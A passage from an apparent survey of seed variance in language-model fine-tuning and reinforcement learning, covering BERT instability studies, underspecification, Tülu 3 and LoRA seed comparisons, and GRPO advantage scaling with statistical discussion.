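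A small sample can miss such failures. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time and five will all succeed 59% of the time. Even after five successes in five runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45%. For a developer who worries that an occasional run will produce an unsafe model, the failure rate matters more than the standard deviation.

Publishing every run's score lets readers see the failures. With enough seeds, a team can also check whether a few bad runs explain a difference between two methods. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* does this by dropping the best and worst fifth of the seeds. In the three comparisons where LoRA did worse, between 76% and 95% of the gap remained, so the typical LoRA run was worse and a few very bad runs widened the gap.

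### Cheaper substitutes for repeated runs

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether the fluctuation in scores between checkpoints of a single training run could stand in for seed variance. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, then compared the spread in scores between runs with the spread among the final checkpoints of one run. Across benchmarks, the checkpoint spread accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

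Researchers can therefore use checkpoint noise to find unreliable benchmarks with little compute. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's *signal* as the largest gap between any two models in a comparison group, and divide it by the checkpoint noise to get a signal-to-noise ratio. On benchmarks with a higher ratio, small models' scores better predicted which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Ai2 used signal-to-noise analysis to design the tests for the Olmo 3 base models (Heineman, 2026, *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*).

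Finer-grained measures also help. A right-or-wrong score does not reflect whether the model nearly chose the correct answer, while the probability the model assigns to that answer changes smoothly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, switching to such a measure raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 in Heineman and colleagues' experiments. However, users see the answers a model writes, and a model can assign more probability to the reference answer without solving more problems.

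A more basic limit of checkpoint noise is that it doesn't give the size of σ_run, even though benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tend to vary between seeds. Checkpoints from one run share the effects of its seed, so if the run fails early, its last ten checkpoints may all have similarly bad scores. The evidence for the correlation also comes from pretraining, and it may not hold for a short fine-tuning run whose learning rate falls to zero.

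The same caution applies to significance tests on training curves. Wang compares two runs that start from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. Pairing by task puts the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raises it to 3.5. That is strong evidence that one run produced better models than the other, but one run per recipe isn't enough to establish that the better run's recipe would win again.

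Teams might also reuse σ from an earlier project, but it can change with the setting. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, detecting the same difference took five seeds with 460 hours of training speech and one with 960 hours. If a team has several similar recipes, pooling their runs to estimate σ is safer than reusing an old value. Ten recipes with three runs each give as precise an estimate of a shared standard deviation as 21 runs of one recipe, provided the spread is similar across the recipes.

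Otherwise the team needs a pilot experiment to estimate σ. Knopov and Shvai found that using the pilot's estimate directly often leads to too few runs, and that using an upper confidence limit largely corrects this. Using the upper end of the 95% confidence interval requires about 39 times as many runs as using the estimate after a three-run pilot, and about 3.3 times as many after a ten-run pilot.

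## What repeated runs of small classifiers showed, 2020 to 2023

The first systematic seed studies of fine-tuned language models used BERT, which Google released in a base and a large size. Researchers adapted BERT to classify text by adding a small output layer with random weights and training the whole network on labelled examples, usually for three passes. The large model was unreliable on small datasets from the start. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) reports that BERT's developers restarted training several times and kept the model that scored best on the development set (questions set aside for comparing models).

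### 2,100 runs with the same settings

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. One seed set the output layer's starting weights and another set the order of the examples. They ran every combination of 25 values of each seed on three tasks, and of 15 values of each on the fourth. The output layer held only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. The last three columns give the standard deviation of the score in points, first over all runs and then averaged over groups of runs that shared one of the two seeds.

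| Task | Training examples | Runs | All runs | Same starting weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 625 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 625 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 8,600 | 625 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST (is the film review positive?) | 67,000 | 225 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

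Dodge and colleagues conclude that starting weights and data order contribute about equally to the spread. The table supports this, but it also shows that fixing either seed alone reduces the spread only slightly. If the two had equal, additive effects, fixing one would cut the MRPC figure from 6.1 to about 4.3, but it only fell to 5.8 or 5.9. Most of the spread must have come from particular combinations of the two, or from another source of randomness.

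On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed and scored about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. These failures account for part of the large spread.

Some seeds seemed better than others. On every task, the best and worst seeds differed significantly at the 5% level, but this is weak evidence because Dodge and colleagues picked them after seeing the results. With 25 seeds there are 300 pairs, and the most extreme pair will often pass such a test by chance. More interestingly, one set of starting weights ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last.

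The best RTE run scored 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model. On MRPC, the best run beat the published scores of three newer models. Part of these gains is luck, since the highest of 625 scores on a few hundred questions usually overstates how good the model from that run is. A published lead of a point or two could easily have come from trying more seeds.

### Why runs failed

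Mosbach and colleagues argued that neither catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned in pretraining, nor a lack of training data caused the failures. Both had been popular explanations among researchers.

They found that failed models had forgotten much of their pretraining, mostly in the top 10 or so of 24 layers. But these models hadn't learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the value for random guessing between two answers, so new learning could hardly have displaced the old. To test the second explanation, that small datasets cause the failures, the group cut three datasets to 1,000 examples. Many more runs failed when models made three passes through the smaller data. When models trained on the smaller data for as many updates as on the full data, only one run in 75 failed. The number of updates mattered more for stability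 than the number of examples, although models trained on less data still scored lower.

In the failed run examined closely, gradients in the lower layers shrank almost to nothing early on, so those layers stopped learning. In a successful run, the gradients also started small but then grew, ending up nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced most failures to a missing step in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies by the learning rate. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too low at first, so standard Adam rescales them. The BERT code left out this *bias correction*, and several widely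 used libraries copied the omission. With the usual settings, it makes the update at step t too large by a factor of

(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t)

Without Adam's bias correction, updates are 3.2 times their intended size at step 1, 6.5 times at step 10, 3.2 times at step 100 and 1.3 times at step 1,000. Three passes through RTE take only about 230 steps in Zhang and colleagues' setup, so the updates were at least twice the intended size throughout. Without the correction, 48% of their RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. The omission made no difference on the much larger MNLI dataset, because most of the training happens after the updates have fallen to about their intended size.

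The two accounts are compatible. Mosbach and colleagues also found that bias correction helped, and they recommend combining it with a small learning rate to keep the gradients from vanishing. The oversized early updates probably pushed some runs into a region where the lower layers could no longer learn.

Their remedy was to restore the correction and train for 20 passes instead of three. Over 25 seeds per task, it gave these results:

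| Task | Default mean | Default standard deviation | Revised mean | Revised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The improvement on RTE is larger than the standard deviations suggest. The default runs had a fairly small spread partly because many of them failed in the same way, scoring about the 53% that a model gets by always giving the more common answer.

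Zhang and colleagues also tried resetting the top few layers to random values before fine-tuning, reasoning that these layers were too specialised for the pretraining task. With bias correction in place, resetting raised the RTE average from 69.5 to 72.6 and reduced the standard deviation from 2.5 to 1.6. Training longer had a similar effect on RTE but slightly lowered the CoLA average. Several methods proposed in earlier papers for stabilising BERT helped much less once the optimizer included bias correction, so they may have been compensating for its absence.

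Successful runs still varied somewhat, even when their training losses were almost equal. Mosbach and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well the models generalise, but a small test set would produce much of the variation anyway. The revised RTE runs had an error rate of 32.7% on 278 questions. For those figures, Jordan's formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.4 points even if every run is equally good, compared with the observed 2.7.

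### Similar scores, different answers

Because equally accurate models can disagree on individual questions, Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, argue that the standard deviation of scores is too narrow a measure. They compared it with six others. Three use the models' outputs:

- Pairwise disagreement is the share of questions on which two models give different answers, averaged over all pairs.
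- Fleiss' kappa, a statistic from studies of human raters, also measures agreement but allows for agreement by chance.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, so it registers a change in confidence even when the answer stays the same.

The other three compare the models' internal activity layer by layer. One of these failed a basic check because it did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones in the lower layers.

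For ten BERT-large runs on RTE, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.8 points, but the average pair of models disagreed on 13.8% of the questions. The choice of measure can change which method looks most stable. Mixout, which randomly swaps weights back to their pretrained values during training, had the smallest standard deviation of the five methods tested on MRPC but the second-highest pairwise disagreement. Resetting the top layers was the only method that beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure.

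Du and Nguyen found that measures of instability agree well when runs are very unstable but disagree when runs are fairly stable. A small standard deviation across runs is therefore a reason to check the individual answers too.

### A hundred models and a shortcut

In these studies, the test questions came from the same source as the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested models on questions from other sources. They fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. As in the Dodge experiment, only the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples varied between runs.

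On ordinary MNLI questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentences built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. This often works, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

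The models varied most on sentences where this word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| Type of sentence | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| With a conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five types | 5% | 55% | 28% |

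Some runs had learned more about word order than others. A tendency to answer "does not follow" more often can't fully explain the higher scores, because every model scored at least 93% on word-overlap pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. None had learned word order well, since guessing would score 50%, and all of them failed on passives.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested the same 100 models for linear connectivity and found two groups separated by loss barriers. The smaller one mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The larger one was more sensitive to grammar, but it had a shortcut of its own, which was to assume that any complete clause inside a true sentence must also be true. (From "If the artist slept, the actor ran", it does not follow that the artist slept.)

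A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes sorting the models by connectivity as essentially equivalent to sorting them by accuracy on these sentences. Juneja and colleagues more cautiously reported a strong correlation, with models near the edge of one group behaving somewhat like those in the other.

Models trained to spot duplicate questions also fell into two groups. During training, a few models near the boundary drifted into the larger group, while the rest moved deeper into their own. Extra training fixed many of the failed runs described above, but it would probably not fix a model that has settled on the wrong shortcut.

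### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a recipe *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave very differently on other data, and nothing in the recipe favours the one the developer wants.

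They distinguish shortcuts that only some runs adopt from flaws in the data. In one medical example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a classifier learned to rely on the marks. Since the marks predicted the label, relying on them would help accuracy in every run. When only some runs adopt a shortcut, the data must permit other solutions that score just as well. A developer could then remove the shortcut without losing accuracy, for example by adding training examples that contradict it.

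To test this on language models, the team pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The correlation between each model's choices and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and was almost unrelated to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08).

For the MNLI models, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07. A low correlation is partly inevitable when 100 scores lie within a point of each other, because their ranking is mostly noise. Whatever the cause, a developer can't find the model with the fewest shortcuts by choosing the highest test score. Scores on different stress tests also correlated only weakly, so a model that avoids one shortcut may well rely on another.

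### Varying the pretraining seed

McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained weights, and suspected that repeating pretraining would add more variation. D'Amour and colleagues ran pretraining five times, and their results supported this. On the pronoun task, models that shared a pretraining run tended to have similar gender correlations.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (*The MultiBERTs*, 2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and released all the models. They then trained five pronoun classifiers on top of each one. Accuracy was steady at about 62.6%, but the correlation between gender bias in the predictions and real occupational statistics ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Training the classifiers caused some of this variation, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot.

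With 25 models, the group could test whether a remedy works in general or only by chance on one model. They continued pretraining each model on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and most of the 25 models improved.

They also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text, which lowered the average slightly further, to 0.19. They tested this second difference with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test items and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value was 0.13, so the extra benefit could easily be due to chance. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, but this ignores the uncertainty that comes from testing only 60 occupations.

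### What carries over to generative models

Most of the outright failures came from conditions that large post-training runs no longer share. The SFT stage of Tülu 3 adds no randomly initialised output layer. It also has about 14,700 updates, and by then a missing bias correction would have no effect on the size of the updates. But many people fine-tune on small datasets. Three passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 32 take only 96 updates, so the number of updates is still worth checking when such runs fail.

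Du and Nguyen's output measures of disagreement work only for classification, so other tasks need different measures. The size of the HANS effect is a poor guide to current models because it comes from a small model and sentences designed to make it fail. Larger models with more varied training data may have fewer shortcuts available, but these studies didn't test that.

The argument about underspecification also applies to models other than classifiers. Selecting a chatbot by its benchmark average leaves open any behaviour that the benchmarks don't measure, and that behaviour may differ between seeds.

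The pretraining seed is harder to study now because few groups can afford to pretrain a large model even twice. A team that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 with 100 seeds still has only one pretraining run, so its results may not hold for another base model trained the same way.

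## Seed variance in supervised fine-tuning of large models

Besides their three 70-billion-parameter runs, Lambert and colleagues ran the SFT stage of Tülu 3 with five seeds at 8 billion parameters. Each score below is an average over 12 benchmarks.

| Seed | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 59.9 | 71.8 |
| 123 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| 456 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| 789 | 59.8 | – |
| 1011 | 59.8 | – |
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 1.33 |

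The spread at 70B is ten times as large, but one low run accounts for most of it. The other two runs are only 0.8 points apart. The 95% intervals for the true standard deviations (0.08 to 0.37 and, at 70B, 0.7 to 8.4) don't overlap, but they are unreliable because of that low run.

Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, shows that comparing the variance of two fine-tuning methods can be misleading when there are only a few runs of each. With three runs of each method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, one method's variance was 71 times the other's, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The ratio fell to 1.9 with a fourth run of each and to 1.2 with six.

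Even if the spreads for the 8B and 70B Tülu 3 models really differ, model size may not be the reason. Their learning rates also differed (5 × 10⁻⁶ for 8B and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 70B), and there is only one base model of each size.

The 8B runs may hardly differ, since evaluation noise could account for the spread in their scores. Ai2 later measured this noise for Olmo 3 on seven of the 12 benchmarks, one of them in a newer version. If the noise were the same here, those seven alone would give the 12-benchmark average a standard deviation of about 0.14, as large as the one across the five seeds. This comparison is rough because the Tülu 3 tests used different settings and may be less noisy.

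The small spread makes the 8B ablations more believable. Removing the WildChat data seemed to lower the score by 1.2 points, but that comparison used the best of the five seeds, which Lambert and colleagues had chosen as their final SFT model. The drop from the average seed is 1.0 point, still several times the spread. At 70B, a one-point drop would be smaller than one standard deviation.

### Three Greek reasoning models

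Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a much larger spread in their project on reasoning in Greek. They used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 4 billion of its roughly 36 billion parameters for each token. They trained LoRA matrices on about 59,000 questions with worked reasoning and tested the results on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. They always took the most probable next token, so sampling added no noise.

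| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range exceeded every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and the seed test overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Before the test, they had spent weeks trying to explain why fine-tuning didn't raise accuracy, and had built five new training sets to fix the supposed problem. The best of their 15 fine-tuned models scored 76.5, compared with 77.2 for the original model. They had also ranked the training examples by how well the reasoning was structured. Training on the top 15,607 examples gave a score of 69.5, a random 15,607 gave 69.0, and the full pool of 62,562 gave 69.5.

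One recipe effect remained credible because it rests on all 15 models rather than a single pair. The six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while the nine that also had a second phase with ordinary conversations mixed in averaged 66.7. A permutation test, which reshuffles the models between the groups, put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at 0.0008. However, the groups also used different versions of the training data. When the test reshuffles only among models trained on the same version, the probability is 0.125, partly because few models remain to compare.

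### What the low run lost

Answers without the requested line can still earn credit, because the scoring program searches the rest of the answer when the line is missing. The 41% of seed 43's answers that lack the line are therefore only weak evidence that the seed damaged just the format.

Most of seed 43's shortfall came from logic, where it scored about 19.5 points below the other two seeds. If the three subjects have equal weight, logic accounts for 6.5 points of the 7.6-point gap in its average.

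The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score is the average of the success rates on the three types. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that changing the seed cut the success rate on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% and left the other two types unaffected. With the new seed, the model answered "unknown" where it had previously answered "true". This alone lowers the logic score by about 22 points, close to the gap in the table. They interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability.

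Their released version of the same model gives some idea of how much formatting can lower scores. It omits the requested line in 24% of its answers on the full Greek benchmark. Counting only the answers that include the line raises its mathematics score from 83.3 to 95.8, almost level with the original model's 96.0. The logic score rises only from 37.3 to 39.5, against 42.7 for the original. The questions it answers with the line may also be easier, which would inflate the adjusted scores. Missing lines can therefore greatly lower a mathematics score but explain little of a low logic score. Seed 43's loss probably came more from a changed habit of answering than from formatting.

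All three models reasoned in Greek, with median reasoning lengths between 132 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that such behaviour is stable across seeds while accuracy is not. However, the language measure was at its maximum, which limited how much it could vary. Relative to their means, reasoning length varied by about 7% and accuracy by about 6%, so length was no more stable than accuracy.

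Fine-tuning cut the median length by more than 850 words, from 1,010 in the original model. The range between seeds was only 20 words, so one run is enough to establish an effect of that size. The effect on accuracy was probably a few points at most, which three runs couldn't measure.

### Steady scores and changing answers

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) also covers individual answers. The only model fine-tuned was RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, although the paper's title refers to large language models. All its weights were trained with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The paper's measure of *consistency* is the average share of questions on which two models agree, the reverse of Du and Nguyen's pairwise disagreement.

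| Task | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 363,846 | 92.0 | 0.07 | 96.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 104,743 | 94.5 | 0.16 | 96.8% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 27,243 | 79.0 | 12.21 | 76.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,427 | 85.1 | 0.24 | 94.8% |
| WiC (word meanings) | 5,428 | 68.4 | 2.83 | 79.1% |
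| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 2,500 | 69.6 | 18.22 | 71.8% |
| RTE, GLUE version | 2,490 | 84.0 | 0.47 | 92.8% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 400 | 73.2 | 12.83 | 67.6% |

On QQP, accuracy barely changed across seeds, yet two models still gave different answers on 4% of the test examples, or about 1,600 of roughly 40,000.

Bui and colleagues also report how often both models in a pair are correct. They give 52.3% for the paraphrase task MRPC and cite it as a sign that steady accuracy can hide unstable answers. That figure can't be right, because two models that are each correct on 90.3% of questions must both be correct on at least 80.7%. Since MRPC has only two possible answers, the reported consistency of 92.2% implies 86.4%. The QQP and BoolQ figures still support the general point.

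The very large standard deviations probably come from failed runs. On MultiRC, the reported figures match four runs at about 84.5% and one that never answered "yes". On the SuperGLUE version of RTE, they roughly match three runs near 83% and two near 50%, the score expected from guessing.

The table's two RTE rows cover the same task with training sets of almost the same size, but the standard deviation is 0.47 in one and 18.22 in the other. The main difference in the listed settings is that the unstable runs had twice the learning rate.

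### LoRA and full fine-tuning

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, results usually varied more across seeds with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters. The paper trains 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds per method. On a BERT-like model, the standard deviation was 1.99 points with LoRA and 0.39 with full fine-tuning. On a model that generates text, it was 1.8 with LoRA and 0.9 with full fine-tuning when an added output layer classified the prompt, and 2.0 and 1.3 when the model wrote the verdict as a word.

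Most of the extra variation on the BERT-like model came from the learning rate. The first comparison used a conventional rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA. In a later search, a quarter of the initial rate worked best for each method. Over 15 new runs of each method at those rates, LoRA's standard deviation fell to 0.65 points and full fine-tuning's rose to about 0.6.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A lower rate might have prevented their low run, though a 35-billion-parameter model may not respond the same way.

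Seed variance may also depend on LoRA's rank, which sets the size of the added matrices. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports results from three seeds per setting for a 60-million-parameter model that turns questions into database queries. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for full fine-tuning and 6.3 for LoRA at rank 2, the smallest rank in the study. But a LoRA variant that stores the original weights in 8 bits had a standard deviation of 0.6, which is indistinguishable from the 0.8 for full fine-tuning with only three runs each.

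Both comparisons use models far below 7 billion parameters. The Tülu 3 and Greek results can't extend the comparisons to larger models, because those projects differ in model, data, tests and learning rate as well as in method.

In Islam's experiments, three runs of the 1.4-billion-parameter model with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and six runs with different seeds had 0.25. Islam hadn't switched on deterministic GPU routines, and the resulting rounding differences were enough to produce about as much variation as a new seed. A study that varies the seed without these routines therefore measures both sources of variation together.

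### Small and large training sets

Tasks with more training data tend to show less variation, but the relationship is weak. Across their tasks, Bui and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between standard deviation and the logarithm of training-set size.

Comparing different amounts of data for one task is fairer. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) does this for a small classifier that learns from labels written by a language model. The standard deviation between runs was 1.59 points with 20% of the data and 0.73 with half. With all the data, scores from four seeds ranged from 86.8% to 86.9%. It is plausible that more data reduces the variation, but the two standard deviations come from only two runs each, too few for a useful estimate.

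A small training set doesn't always produce a wide spread between runs. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) includes a baseline that trains LoRA on a very small set of inputs made of random numbers. Over three runs of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the baseline's standard deviations on three benchmarks ranged from 0.31 to 0.8 points. Such brief training probably leaves the model close to its starting point, which is the same in every run. The unstable BERT runs, by contrast, also trained a randomly initialized output layer.

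Data quality can matter as much as quantity. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on classification data with 40% of the labels wrong either tolerated the errors or collapsed, depending on the seed. The paper suggests that this much noise puts the model near a threshold, where small differences in training can decide the outcome.

### Averages, single benchmarks and failed runs

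The results for models of 7 billion parameters or more are as follows:

| Model and method | Runs | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA with 4-bit weights (Islam) | 3 per method | Average of 8 benchmarks | 0.11 and 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning (Lambert and colleagues) | 5 | Average of 12 benchmarks | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA (*Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*) | 3 | MMLU; GSM8K; MBPP | 0.35; 0.48; 0.8 |
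| Qwen3-14B, LoRA (same study) | 3 | MMLU; GSM8K; MBPP | 0.31; 0.41; 0.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, LoRA (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 3 | Average of 3 subjects | 4.4 |
| Same models | 3 | Logic alone | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full fine-tuning (Lambert and colleagues) | 3 | Average of 12 benchmarks | 1.33 |

Averages over many benchmarks often vary little between seeds, partly because averaging 12 independent scores with equal spreads divides the standard deviation by about 3.5. The standard deviation of 0.13 points for the 8B Tülu 3 models could therefore correspond to about 0.45 points on each benchmark. A team that cares about one skill will learn more from the spread on that skill than from the spread of the average.

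The spread across seeds on a single benchmark can also depend on the training method. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026), ordinary LoRA scored between 28.5% and 28.9% on GSM8K with three seeds, while the PivotLoRA variant scored 31.9%, 36.1% and 31.7%. The standard deviation was 0.19 points for ordinary LoRA and about 2.5 for PivotLoRA. The paper notes that PivotLoRA's smallest gain exceeds ordinary LoRA's spread, but PivotLoRA's own spread is the larger source of uncertainty, and a paired test on the three gains gives p = 0.08. Safety results can also vary with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

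Averaging over benchmarks gives less protection when a whole run goes wrong. The low 70B run scored 2.2 points below the mean of the other two. To lower a 12-benchmark average by that much, a model must lose about 26 points on one benchmark or smaller amounts on several.

The two largest models in the table have the widest spreads in their averages, and in both cases most of the spread comes from one low run out of three. Larger models may fail more often, or the two unrelated projects could have had similar results by chance. To tell which, a study would need to run one recipe at several model sizes, with ten or more seeds at each.

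## Seed variance and instability in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it samples itself, so an early lucky answer can change what it learns and therefore what it samples next.

### One update with eight answers

If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and the recipe samples eight answers to each question, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight are wrong and the question has no effect on the weights.

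Another seed might produce one correct answer among the eight. The average reward is then 0.125, so under the Olmo 3 scheme the correct answer counts as +0.875 and each wrong one as −0.125. The update makes the correct answer's tokens more probable. Suppose this raises the success rate on the question to 15%. The next time the question comes up, the chance of eight wrong answers is 27%, so this run is more likely to keep learning from it. If the correct answer used a particular method, such as writing a short program, the update may also make that method more common on other questions.

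Many recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also divides each value by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of eight, this gives:

| Correct answers | Value of each correct answer | Value of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success therefore counts seven times as much as a success in a group with only one failure. Some recipes leave out the division because it gives too much weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves.

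The signal vanishes most often on very hard and very easy questions. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have answers that are all right or all wrong, but at 5% or 95% about two-thirds do. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed runs, describes a run training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics in which the loss was zero on 70% of steps and the model learned steadily on the rest. Verma recommends training on questions that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

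### Repeated runs

Researchers training simulated robots ran into this problem before those training language models did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running animal ten times with identical settings but different seeds. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant. Papers at the time often reported five runs or fewer. However, the networks in this experiment started from random weights, so the result may exaggerate how much seeds matter when fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

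Researchers still rarely repeat training runs of language models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using five seeds for each of three methods. Their own method averaged 42.8% over seven benchmarks and AutoRefine, an earlier reinforcement learning method, averaged 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The gap is almost five standard errors, so seed variance alone is unlikely to explain it. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. On Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, the standard deviations were between 2.2 and 2.8 points.

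In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to improve machine learning code. The seed changed the order of the tasks and the sampled attempts. Three runs that rewarded only final success succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of attempts, with a mean of 47.9% and a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. Adding a reward for useful individual steps raised the mean to 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

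That 20.8-point gain is far larger than any plausible seed effect. The small standard deviations are less informative. Each score comes from 250 attempts, which alone could give a standard error of up to 3.2 points, so the three runs may hardly differ. With only three runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation of 1.0 extends to 6.3. All the runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the standard deviations exclude variation from the earlier stages.

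The widest spread comes from *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to adjust the pixels of an image that accompanies every prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Three seeds scored between 68.4% and 83.2% on ToolMind, a test of writing correct tool calls. The runs separated after about 100 steps. The same reinforcement learning algorithm with LoRA, or with a *soft prompt* (a set of trainable vectors placed before the text), gave scores within 1.6 points of each other.

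| Method and model | Runs | Score | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine, 3B (Ma and colleagues) | 5 | Average of 7 benchmarks | 0.8 |
| SD-Search, 3B (Ma and colleagues) | 5 | Average of 7 benchmarks | 0.8 |
| Final reward only, 35B (Yu and colleagues) | 3 | 25 coding tasks | 1.0 |
| With step rewards, 35B (Yu and colleagues) | 3 | 25 coding tasks | 0.6 |
| LoRA, 0.8B (Chudoba and colleagues) | 3 | Each of 5 tasks | 0.8 to 1.6 |
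| Soft prompt, 0.8B (Chudoba and colleagues) | 3 | Each of 5 tasks | 0.6 to 2.7 |
| Image, 0.8B (Chudoba and colleagues) | 3 | Each of 5 tasks | 1.7 to 7.4 |

Since LoRA and the soft prompt were stable on ToolMind, sampled answers alone can't explain the spread of the image runs. The image was also trained with a different optimizer and learning rate, and its effect has to pass through the part of the model that processes pictures.

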